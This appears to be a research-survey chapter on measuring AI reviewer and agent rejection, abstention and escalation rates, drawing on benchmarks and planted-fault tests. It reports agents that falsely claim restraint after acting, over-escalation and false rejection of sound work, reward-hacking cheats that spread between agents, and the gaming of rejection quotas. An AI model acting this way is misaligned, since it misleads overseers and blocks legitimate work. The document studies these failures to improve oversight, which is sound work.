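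| | Act | Abstain | Paired | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| **GPT-4o** | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

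Paired accuracy averaged 45.7% across all 17 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place, but Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have done, while Claude was the only model with a higher abstain accuracy than act accuracy. The models differed both in how often they acted and in how well they distinguished tasks they should do from tasks they should abstain from. *d′*, which measures the second difference, ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for the best model when abstention was treated as the response to be detected.

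Over three runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 16.2% of the should-abstain tasks and Kimi K2.5's on 37.3%, although each model's overall paired accuracy changed by only about three percentage points. A single abstention is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat the same work again.

### What counts as abstaining?

AgentAbstain uses two checks to decide whether an agent abstained. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, software searches the tool calls for the action the agent should have withheld. A language-model judge, GPT-5.4, then reads the agent's final message. The judge counts refusals, requests for clarification and warnings about the problem as abstentions, along with cases where the agent did only the safe parts of a task. Warnings given after the action and system errors don't count. For tasks that only ask for information, the judge decides alone.

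The judge's prompt specified whether the agent was supposed to act or abstain, which could bias the judge toward the expected answer in close cases. In a check of 200 responses, however, the judge's label differed from the majority label of three human annotators only four times. In all four cases, the judge labeled the response an abstention and the majority did not.

On the should-abstain versions, agents properly abstained in 59.9% of runs and carried on in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action but never mentioned a problem. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have held back. Scoring only actions would count the silent halts as abstentions, while scoring only words would count the false claims. Counting silent halts as abstentions would raise Kimi K2.5's paired accuracy from 33.5% to 57.6%.

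A missing action may not reflect restraint. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have abstained, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. They would have looked careful in a log that showed only completed transfers.

Liu and colleagues also excluded 83 runs that ended without a usable response. The agent reached its 30-turn limit in 77 of them, produced empty output in four, and was blocked by the provider's policy in two. Counting all of these as failures barely changed the ranking, but a production log that counted them as abstentions would mix agents that ran out of turns with agents that declined to answer. The benchmark doesn't test delegation between agents, so its results don't estimate how well a downstream agent would review upstream work.

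### When the code erases an abstention

An agent can also abstain without the log showing it. *DiaSentinel* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes-screening system built for use inside a hospital. The system estimates each patient's risk and writes a report whose recommendations cite clinical guidelines. A language-model judge then checks whether the cited passages support the recommendations.

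In a test with 20 supported and 20 unsupported claims, the check flagged 16 of the unsupported claims and none of the supported ones. The judge endorsed one of the four missed claims and returned "uncertain" for the other three, which the code counted as passes.

If the code had flagged uncertain verdicts, the check would have caught 19 of the 20 unsupported claims, but it would also have wrongly flagged any supported claims that drew an uncertain verdict. The test was small and used synthetic cases, so it can't show how often unsupported claims with uncertain verdicts would get through with real patients. The 80% detection rate describes the judge and the code together. As with the coffee-ordering gate that didn't use its judge's notes, builders can separate the judge's performance from the code's only if they keep the original verdict as well as the final status.

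The code may have had less effect here than in a system that blocks output, because this check only annotates the report and a physician decides what to do about a flag. Still, a physician who sees a pass has less reason to look closely than one who sees that the judge was unsure.

### When a team escalates more

The way builders arrange agents can raise escalation rates. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested whether models correctly choose whether to cooperate with a request, refuse it or escalate it to a higher authority. They drew 600 scenarios from sources such as aviation accident and emergency-management reports, with each of the three responses correct in a third of them. They worded each request in four ways: neutrally, or with pressure from urgency, authority or social conformity.

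Eight models worked in three arrangements. In the simplest, one agent decided alone. In the second, a specialist considered whether the request broke policy, might cause hidden harm or needed oversight, then advised a final agent. In the third, three specialists each took one of those questions. If they disagreed, they read one another's views and could revise their own before the final agent decided. Over-escalation is the share of cases that the system escalated when it should have cooperated or refused.

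| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Average over-escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| **One specialist and a final agent** | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| **Three specialists and a final agent** | 55.5% | 28.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most. With three specialists instead of a single agent, its over-escalation rose from 7.2% to 56.1% and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 55.4%. But two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, became more accurate with three specialists, and the Llama model never over-escalated in any arrangement.

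Part of the increase came from how the final agent combined the advice. Mistral Small followed a lone specialist's recommendation 69.8% of the time when it was to escalate, but 0.2% of the time when it was to cooperate. A simple majority vote among the specialists produced less over-escalation for most models. Removing the oversight specialist also reduced over-escalation. With Phi-4, the rate fell from 41.9% to 22.7%, and accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.6%.

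Sheshanarayana and Magar stress that each specialist's job was to look for a reason not to cooperate, so the results may not apply to other kinds of deliberation. They also ran each arrangement only once per model, and most of the models were small. Even so, over-escalation quadrupled with just one specialist, and accuracy barely improved. A builder who adds reviewers and sees more escalations can't assume the new reviewers are finding more faults.

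### Setting a threshold for deferral

Builders can also use a statistical rule to decide when to defer to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied such a rule to three language models that debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In the main test, 586 of 4,158 debates ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer, so unanimity wasn't a safe signal to act.

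In each round, every model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and software averages them. The rule then uses a method called conformal prediction, which sets its threshold from questions with known answers. For each of these *n* calibration questions, the software computes

*s* = 1 − (average probability of the correct answer)

The score *s* is high when the models assigned the correct answer a low probability. The software sorts the scores for all *n* questions from lowest to highest and sets *t* to the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of misses the builder will tolerate. With 199 questions and an *α* of 5%, *t* is the 190th score.

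For a new question, the software keeps every answer with an average probability of at least 1 − *t*, which is 3% if *t* is 0.97. When one answer remains, the system acts on it. When several remain, it sends them to a person as a shortlist, and when none remain, it asks for a full review.

The guarantee holds if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that their order carries no information. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any position among all 200, so there is at least a 190 in 200 chance that it is no higher than *t* and the correct answer stays on the list. The models' probabilities don't have to be accurate, but poor ones make the lists longer. On law questions, the final threshold required an average probability of only 0.3% for an answer to stay, and the average list had 6.9 of the 10 options.

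The guarantee applies to the share of lists that contain the correct answer. This share is also called "coverage", but it is not the same as an agent's coverage. The guarantee holds on average over all questions, not for each subject or for the cases where the system acts. If 5% of lists miss the correct answer and the system acts on 20% of questions, all the misses could fall among those questions, which would make a quarter of its actions wrong.

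The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't hold if the system stops the debate as soon as one answer remains, as it did in some of the tests. It also doesn't hold if new questions differ from the calibration set, or if a builder changes the pipeline without recalibrating. Wang and colleagues argue that builders should calibrate the pipeline's combined output, not each agent separately.

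At *α* = 5%, the conformal rule would have deferred 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones, so it did distinguish between them. A much simpler rule, acting only when the top answer had an average probability of at least 95%, also did so, deferring 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal rule's advantages are its guarantee and its shortlist. The shortlist would be less useful to a reviewer who can only accept or reject, since a list containing both verdicts doesn't show which is more likely.

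The deferral rates varied widely between subjects. In mathematics, the rule deferred only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers. In law, it deferred 97.5% of them, but also 95.9% of the unanimous right answers, so a deferral in law was almost no evidence that the models had made a mistake.

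## What else changes how often an agent rejects?

Changes much smaller than adding specialists can also move a rejection rate, in four ways. The agent may receive work with a different base error rate. Its criterion may shift, or its discrimination may change. The way its rejections are counted may also change while the agent behaves exactly as before.

An agent's rejection rate also depends on the base error rate. Agent A from the earlier example catches 90% of faults and rejects 2% of sound work. If a better upstream model lowers the base error rate from 10% to 5%, agent A's rejection rate falls from 10.8% to 6.4%. Someone who saw only the log might think the agent had become lax, even though its standards hadn't changed.

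Shifts in the criterion are harder to notice because they can happen without anyone intending them. Besides the work under review, an agent's input may include the upstream agent's account of its own checks, the reviewing agent's own earlier reviews, and instructions about what to return. Any of these can make the reviewing agent reject more or less readily.

### Explanations that arrive with the work

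Upstream agents often send an account of how they reached their answer. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, five models reviewed recommendations with and without such accounts. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The reviewing model saw four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. In the sound version, the assistant recommended a restaurant that met all three requirements. In the faulty version, it recommended one that was too expensive, and one excerpt complained about an $80 meal there.

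The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the assistant's account. Some versions had no account, and others had a four-step summary or a longer account in which the assistant went through the requirements one by one and declared each satisfied. In the longest version, the assistant also said it had specifically rechecked one requirement, which in the faulty cases was the one the restaurant failed. The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table pools the five models' results from the half in which the excerpts didn't identify the restaurant.

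| Account | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected | *d′* | Criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| **Short summary** | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| **Requirement by requirement** | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| **With a claimed recheck** | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longer accounts made the models reject more sound work, but didn't lead them to accept faulty work. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of sound recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one. The increases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were much smaller and could be due to chance. For a pipeline where 10% of the work is faulty, the pooled rates imply that the rejection rate would rise from 45% to 64%, and almost all of the extra rejections would be mistakes.

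Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the criterion, since *d′* stayed roughly constant. They are probably right, but *d′* is imprecise here. The models caught every fault with the two longest accounts, so *d′* for those accounts depends on the standard correction for perfect scores. When an agent already catches nearly every fault, making it readier to reject mostly adds false rejections, and *H* − *F* fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

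Some false rejections came from how the evidence was presented. Labeling each excerpt with the restaurant it described cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false-rejection rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons for false rejections were that the model couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described, and the labels eliminated that reason. Even with labels, longer accounts raised false rejections in the three open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). In about half of the remaining false rejections, the model treated a requirement as unmet because no excerpt confirmed it.

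Chen and colleagues calculate that if half the work is faulty, a detailed account is worth including only when missing a fault is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. If 10% is faulty and the detection and false-rejection rates stay the same, the threshold rises to about 135 times.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in 14 models that can read images. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, was correct. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. When the answer came with a short justification, those rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. Step-by-step reasoning had a slightly larger effect, and explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques did no better on average than plain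 ones.

Here the criterion *c* moved toward acceptance by about 0.4, with no clear average change in *d′*. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the models accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The shift toward acceptance required an explanation that fit the answer. Generic filler text made the models very slightly more likely to reject, and an explanation from a different question raised their rejection of right answers by about 31 points.

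The choice of models can't fully explain why the two experiments' results conflict, since both tested Gemma 3 27B. Its false-rejection rate rose from 37% to 58% with the longest account in the unlabelled restaurant task, but fell from 33% to 18% with a plain justification in the image task.

One difference between the tasks is their difficulty. The restaurant evidence was plain text that was enough to decide the answer, and the models caught 99% of faults without any account. On the images, they rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers by themselves, which left more room for an explanation to influence them. Difficulty can't fully explain the difference, because persuasive explanations also reduced rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on a set of easy questions that the models answered correctly 93% of the time.

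The explanations also differed in content. Chen and colleagues' explanations mostly asserted that checks had been done, which gave the reviewer more claims to verify and little help verifying them. Cai and colleagues' explanations gave reasons specific to the image and the answer, which a reviewer could mistake for evidence. Neither experiment varied both the difficulty and the type of content, so it isn't clear which matters more. A builder who starts attaching explanations to handoffs can expect the rejection rate to change but can't assume whether it will rise or fall.

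### Earlier reviews in the same conversation

An agent that reviews several handoffs in one conversation has its earlier reviews in its input when it starts the next one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether a single earlier review affects the next. Models checked step-by-step solutions to math problems, and human annotators had verified some of these solutions as correct. In the main condition, the conversation already contained a model's check of a solution to another problem and its response to a request to repair that solution. In the control condition, it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. The request to check the new solution was identical in both conditions.

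The experiment covered three models and five wordings of the request. In all 15 combinations, the earlier episode lowered the false-rejection rate, by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points. With no earlier conversation and the main wording, two of the models each wrongly rejected roughly a fifth of the correct solutions, while Ministral 3 14B rejected 69%.

The researchers also gave the models solutions with known errors, to check whether a lower false-rejection rate meant that the models had become better judges. With the main wording, the episode lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 6.5 points and error detection by 0.3 to 1.6 points, compared with no earlier conversation. The criterion moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift was statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in *d′*, which measures discrimination, was significant. Discrimination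 may still have improved slightly, since most of the estimated changes in *d′* were positive and the test for them was only half as sensitive as the test for the criterion.

Leniency helped here because most of the false rejections had no merit. One researcher read 50 of Ministral's false rejections from runs without an earlier episode and judged 41 to be simply wrong. In one, the model accepted a calculation as correct and then objected to its units. The same shift would be harmful in an agent that was already too lenient.

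Ministral became even more lenient after an episode in which it had found and repaired an error, which counts against the idea that an earlier approval makes the model expect another. This test worked cleanly only on Ministral, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim to know the mechanism.

The effect also isn't universal. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because even strong instructions to be strict or lenient hardly changed their false-rejection rates. The earlier episode raised false rejections by 1.6 points in one of them. The main tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, two of the models wrongly rejected only about 6% of correct solutions to begin with, and the episode reduced false rejections by just over one point.

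Two copies of the same agent could have different rejection rates because one starts a new conversation for every handoff and the other doesn't.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

Builders often ask a reviewing agent to explain its verdict, hoping for a more careful review. Jin and Chen (2026) reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking for an explanation makes models reject correct code more often. They asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement, using three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second asked for a verdict and an explanation, and the third also asked for a corrected program whenever the verdict was negative.

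On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to propose a fix as well. The effect was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went from 25.6% with the first prompt to 34.1% with the third, and Mistral Small rejected a slightly smaller share of correct programs when it had to explain. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, and in another 14% it cited a requirement that the task didn't contain.

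Farrag calculates that the average false-rejection rate across all five models and three benchmarks rose from 41.9% with the first prompt to 60.7% with the third. The share of buggy programs that the models accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The models rejected more correct programs as well as more buggy ones, so most of the change was in the criterion. The averages give a *d′* of about 1.4 for the first prompt and 1.1 for the third, so discrimination may have fallen slightly too.

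Farrag's code-review study from November 2026 repeated this experiment with newer models. Farrag audited the labels and found that the released code for one benchmark defined tests for each program but never ran them. Farrag then excluded programs whose labels failed an independent check and added Java translations. The resulting false-rejection rate was 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for a fix as well. Asking for all three hardly changed how many buggy programs the models accepted.

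Many of the remaining false rejections were not mistakes either. Farrag examined the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the fullest prompt and found that at least 77 were defective. One defective program in the benchmarks was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Correcting the labels gave the much lower rates mentioned earlier, 3.7% with a verdict alone and 5.9% with the fullest prompt. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that models had rejected, so undiscovered defects in accepted programs could make these rates slightly too low.

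Wrong labels change only how many of an agent's rejections we count as mistakes, not how often it rejects.

The prompt affects how often models reject correct programs, but less than the original percentages suggest. Under the original scoring, Farrag's models rejected 1.37 times as many correct programs with the fullest prompt as with the verdict-only prompt. The ratio in Jin and Chen's experiment was similar, at 1.45, but Farrag's models started from a much lower rate. Stronger models also seem less affected. Claude Opus 5.5's false-rejection rate rose by 1.9 points, compared with 7.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

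The developer gets proposed fixes in return for the extra false rejections. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their edits failed the tests or wouldn't run. A pipeline that applies such fixes automatically could therefore raise its own base error rate by rejecting sound work.

What an agent is told about a later repair can change its verdict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told Qwen3.6-27B either that it would repair the solution only if it reported an error, or that it would repair it in any case. The model wrongly rejected solutions about three percentage points more often under the first instruction, whereas a model that avoided work would have reported fewer errors.

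### Telling an agent how common faults are

Builders may also tell a reviewing agent what to expect, for example that the upstream agent is wrong about half the time. An agent that tries to make as few mistakes as possible should take this into account, because the more common faults are, the weaker the evidence it needs to justify a rejection. In the bell-curve model, when both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best criterion is

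*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*

where *p* is the base error rate the agent believes. Take an agent with a *d′* of 2 that receives 1,000 handoffs, 100 of them faulty. If it believes the true rate of 10%, its best criterion is 1.10, and it rejects 46 faulty pieces and 16 sound ones. If someone has told it that half the work is faulty, its best criterion is 0, and it rejects 84 faulty pieces and 143 sound ones. One sentence in the prompt has raised the rejection rate from 6% to 23%, while the work and the agent's discrimination are the same.

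Real models don't follow this rule exactly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open-weight models on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds of AI authorship before the model reads a text from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for every text by 16. The models adjusted their odds by less than that before post-training, the training that turns a model into an assistant, and most adjusted by more after it.

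Judging authorship is a poor proxy for checking errors, and these models did it badly, often rating human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. But if reviewing agents overreact to a stated base rate as these models did, even an accurate base rate will shift their rejection rates more than it should.

### Retries and faulty gates

Some changes in the rejection rate come from the software around the agents. In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) studied 147 recorded failures on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In twelve distinct incidents, the platform's enforcement layer blocked correct work. Much of that layer consists of gates, automatic checks that work must pass before it can continue.

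One gate rejected a standard piece of code 16 times across four services, even though the documentation for the framework the agents were using recommends it. Another gate sent test requests without the headers that identify a user, so the service correctly refused them. The gate then rejected the service six times in about an hour for the same reason, and no change to the service could have made it pass. In the worst incident, an agent spent 107 turns without getting a change accepted, because a rule kept it from even reading the file that contained the defect.

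Such loops inflate a rejection rate if the log counts attempts. Suppose a gate rejects ten sound items out of 1,000, and agents submit each of the ten five times before giving up. The log then contains 50 rejections in 1,040 attempts, or 4.8%, although the gate blocked only 1% of the items. Counting attempts is useful for estimating wasted effort, but a builder who wants to know how an agent judges should count each item once.

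Retries can also change which work gets through. If an agent catches a fault 90% of the time and each verdict is independent, a faulty item submitted unchanged up to three times has a 27% chance of getting through, instead of 10%. But verdicts on the same item are usually far from independent. In Farrag's data, 167 rejections of programs labelled correct got a second review, and only 28 became acceptances. Most would have become acceptances if each verdict had been independent and followed the models' average rates. Retrying therefore rescues some sound work and lets through some faulty work, but probably less of each than if verdicts were independent.

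Shaikh and colleagues also found that their platform recorded three different refusals as the same outcome, though none was a judgment about the quality of the work: an agent had stopped making progress, an agent had used up its budget, or the system had correctly blocked a duplicate request.

To catch faulty gates, the platform now tests 13 of them on known-correct work at each startup, and won't run if any gate rejects that work. The team also damaged each piece of work to confirm that the gate would reject the damaged version. Together, these tests check both *F* and *H*, though only on a few familiar examples. The twelve incidents don't show how common faulty gates are, because the same team built the platform, diagnosed its failures and decided which to record.

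### When rejected work spreads anyway

A reviewer can reject nearly all faulty work without stopping other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. Agents could also see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

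In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) cheated too, even though the cheat was nearly always labeled "rejected". In a separate experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When software assigned the labels instead and marked a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated. A note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

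Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and that they also learn how to cheat from the record. Honest programs all failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass it. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid didn't test this.

This kind of copying raises the base error rate. If the share of agents that cheat rises from 7% to 34% and the reviewer catches nearly every cheat, it will reject almost five times as many cheats, even though its own behavior hasn't changed. The rejection rate would look like stricter oversight when it actually rose because more upstream agents are cheating.

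False rejections can have a similar effect. In most of the experiments, the software accepted only code that passed the visible tests, so it rejected every honest program. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed, 14% of them cheated, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty record.

Warnings prevented more cheating when they came early. When a team's record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that number to 18. If the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

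A similar cheat spread at Google DeepMind without anyone planting it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. A quarter of the agents began auditing, boycotting and filing complaints. Vaid points out that the agents that reported the cheat had no way to stop it. Any friction metric for that group would have risen sharply, but only after the exploit had begun to spread.

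### When a rejection rate becomes a target

A builder might set a minimum rejection rate, perhaps to keep the reviewing agent from approving work without checking it. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. A rejection rate is especially vulnerable because an agent can raise it without getting better at telling good work from bad.

Suppose agent A, which rejects 108 of 1,000 handoffs, must now reject at least 150. If its discrimination stays the same, it has to lower its criterion. In the bell-curve model, it would then catch 96 of the 100 faults instead of 90, and wrongly reject 54 sound pieces instead of 18. Of the 42 extra rejections, 36 would be mistakes. With a maximum of 50 rejections, agent A would miss about 50 faults instead of 10.

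Changing the prompt may be enough to meet a target rejection rate. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-35B a strongly worded instruction to be strict, its false-rejection rate rose by 12.3 percentage points. Just restating the task raised it by 6.8 points. An instruction to be lenient lowered Ministral's false-rejection rate by 13.9 points.

An agent could reach a minimum rejection rate even more easily by rejecting at random or objecting to trivial details in otherwise sound work. The builder could also reach it by counting retries as separate rejections or using a worse upstream model that produces more faults. Each of these would produce the same apparent improvement in the log without requiring better judgment.

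Vaid's results suggest that agents may find such shortcuts themselves once they know how the system scores them. When one added sentence told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents wrote code rather than reviewing it, and Vaid didn't test rejection quotas. Still, a reviewing agent that knows its quota has a similar incentive to meet the quota instead of reviewing the work properly.

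A fixed minimum rejection rate also becomes more harmful as the upstream agent improves. If the base error rate falls to 2%, an agent that must reject 10% of its handoffs has to reject at least 8.2% of the sound ones, even if it catches every fault.

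## Does the agent catch errors planted in its input?

A builder can measure an agent's detection and false-rejection rates directly by planting faults in the work it receives. Waiting for real faults is often impractical because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, many are too rare or too unsafe to reproduce in a live system. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect real outputs from the upstream agent and confirm that each one is sound.
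2. Make two copies of each output. Plant a fault in one copy and leave the other clean.
3. Check that the fault really makes the work wrong and that nothing else differs between the copies.
4. Give the downstream agent each copy in a separate conversation, with its usual instructions and tools, and don't tell it about the test.
5. Subtract the share of clean copies it rejects from the share of faulty copies it rejects.

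In the running example, 10% of ordinary outputs are unsound. If they were all assumed sound and used as the clean copies, Agent A's false-rejection rate would appear to be 10.8%, the same as its overall rejection rate, even though it rejects only 2% of sound work.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a language model plants the errors. It is instructed to make "a minimal fluent edit" and preserve everything unrelated. For a factual error, it changes a concrete detail such as a date or a quantity. Traces of a planted error can also end up in the clean condition. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a test that gave some travel-planning agents details of the wrong destination. In the clean condition, the booking agent's history and goals still named the wrong airport.

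Work labeled faulty may be sound. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for designing chips. One module in each pair was correct and the other had failed its tests. In six of the first 120 pairs, the "faulty" module worked and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all missed faults until Mahmud removed them. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) guard against such mistakes by examining a test case by hand whenever a benchmark's own checker contradicts the intended label.

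The builder also has to decide what counts as a catch. An agent that mentions an error to reject it has caught it, but the scoring program in the travel-planning test counted such mentions as hallucinations. An agent can also avoid an error without reporting it. Most of the judge agents in Xie and colleagues' court simulation did this with a planted false fact.

### Why the clean copy is indispensable

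Scoring agents only on how many faulty modules they reject favors agents that reject almost everything. On the 114 pairs that Mahmud kept, GPT-4.1 rejected 98.2% of the faulty modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 96.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, compared with 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Subtracting the rejection rate for correct modules from the rate for faulty ones (*H* − *F*) gives 0.39 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

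Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faults, while false-rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The difference between good and bad reviewers therefore came almost entirely from how often they rejected correct modules. Programs that language models write to check other agents' work can also reject correct work. On a set of command-line tasks, the programs from Zhang and colleagues' system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

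The test shouldn't show the agent the correct and flawed copies together, because a downstream agent in a real pipeline has no correct copy to compare against. When Mahmud showed models a correct and a flawed module and asked which was correct, most did better than when they judged each module separately.

A single pair of flawed and corrected inputs is weak evidence that an agent catches errors. *Pipeline Verification*, a page from a project for the website software Drupal, describes a planted security hole that opened an administrators' settings page to everyone. The reviewing model blocked the change and passed a corrected version. The page concludes that the reviewer can tell bad changes from good ones, but an agent that rejects half of everything at random would produce the same result one time in four. The corrected version also added a missing test that the reviewer had asked for,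 so the two versions differed in more than the security hole.

### 637 pairs from an AI assistant's records

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from recordings of an AI personal assistant at work. It has 49 pairs for each of 13 kinds of fault, or 637 in total. For each copy, a verifier had to decide whether one statement about the episode was true, such as that the assistant had successfully called a certain tool. The table shows six of the 13 faults.

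| Kind of fault | Faulty copy | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped call** | Lacks a successful tool call and its result | Keeps both |
| **Reordered call** | Has a tool call after the assistant's final reply | Has the call before the reply |
| **False claim** | Adds a claim about something the assistant never did | Adds a claim about something it did |
| **State mismatch** | Has a stored value that differs from the reported one | Has matching values |
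| **Silent write failure** | Lacks a stored value that a tool reported | Keeps the value |
| **Blameless failure** | Shows a service error after a tool call | Shows a successful result |

For false claims, the researchers added a sentence to both copies, so a verifier couldn't succeed just by noticing an extra sentence.

Because the researchers made every edit themselves, they knew the right verdict for each copy. They also excluded episodes where the edit might not have worked. For example, if the assistant had made the same tool call twice, deleting one would have left the statement true. For faults in stored data, the original value had to appear exactly once.

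All the verifiers in the next table used GPT-5.6 Sol. The trace is the full record of the assistant's messages and tool calls, and the state is the data and files left at the end. Detection is the share of faulty copies that received the right verdict, and false alarms are the share of clean copies that received a wrong one.

| Verifier | Evidence besides the final reply | Detection | False alarms | Difference |
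|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sauron** | State and trace | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| **Autorubric with trace** | Trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| **Gandalf with trace** | State and trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| **Agent-as-a-Judge** | State and trace | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| **Gandalf** | State | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| **Archipelago** | Changes in state | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| **Autorubric** | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

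A verifier that called every statement true would score 0.08. It would get zero on 12 kinds of fault and a perfect score on blameless failures, where the statement that the assistant attempted the call is true in both copies.

Adding the trace raised Gandalf's score from 0.09 to 0.67 and Autorubric's from −0.17 to 0.71, with the same model and grading instructions. Their low scores were therefore mostly due to missing evidence. But even with both the state and the trace, Gandalf scored −0.27 on state mismatches, meaning it gave more wrong verdicts on clean copies than right verdicts on faulty ones. Sauron, which scored 0.90 on state mismatches, retrieves small portions of the record as needed and checks each claim against its source before using it to support a verdict. Sauron did worst on reordered calls, scoring 0.69, while Autorubric with the trace scored a perfect 1.00.

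Sanayei and colleagues developed both Sauron and the test, and all the episodes came from one assistant. The test also leaves out faults in communication between agents, so its scores don't estimate how well a downstream agent would check another agent's work.

### Altered numbers in research papers

In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) planted 553 faults in the results tables of two machine-learning papers. Some faults swapped two values, and others changed a number just enough to make a claim false, such as the claim that one method beats another on every dataset. Automated checks confirmed that only the intended cells had changed.

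The researchers then compared a deterministic checker (ordinary software with no language model) with two judges based on GPT-6 Luna. One of the judges could use a calculator. All three received the claim, a list of the comparisons it required, and the numbers. The checker found all 553 faults, the judge without a calculator found 342 (62%), and the judge with one found 319 (58%).

To get credit, a judge had to identify a comparison that the planted fault affected. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim because of a different comparison. The other judge did so in 75 of its 234 misses. Counting any correct rejection would raise their scores to 85% and 71%. The stricter score better tests whether an agent found the planted fault, because 265 of the faulty tables came from originals that already contradicted the claim elsewhere. A judge could correctly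 reject those tables without noticing the edit.

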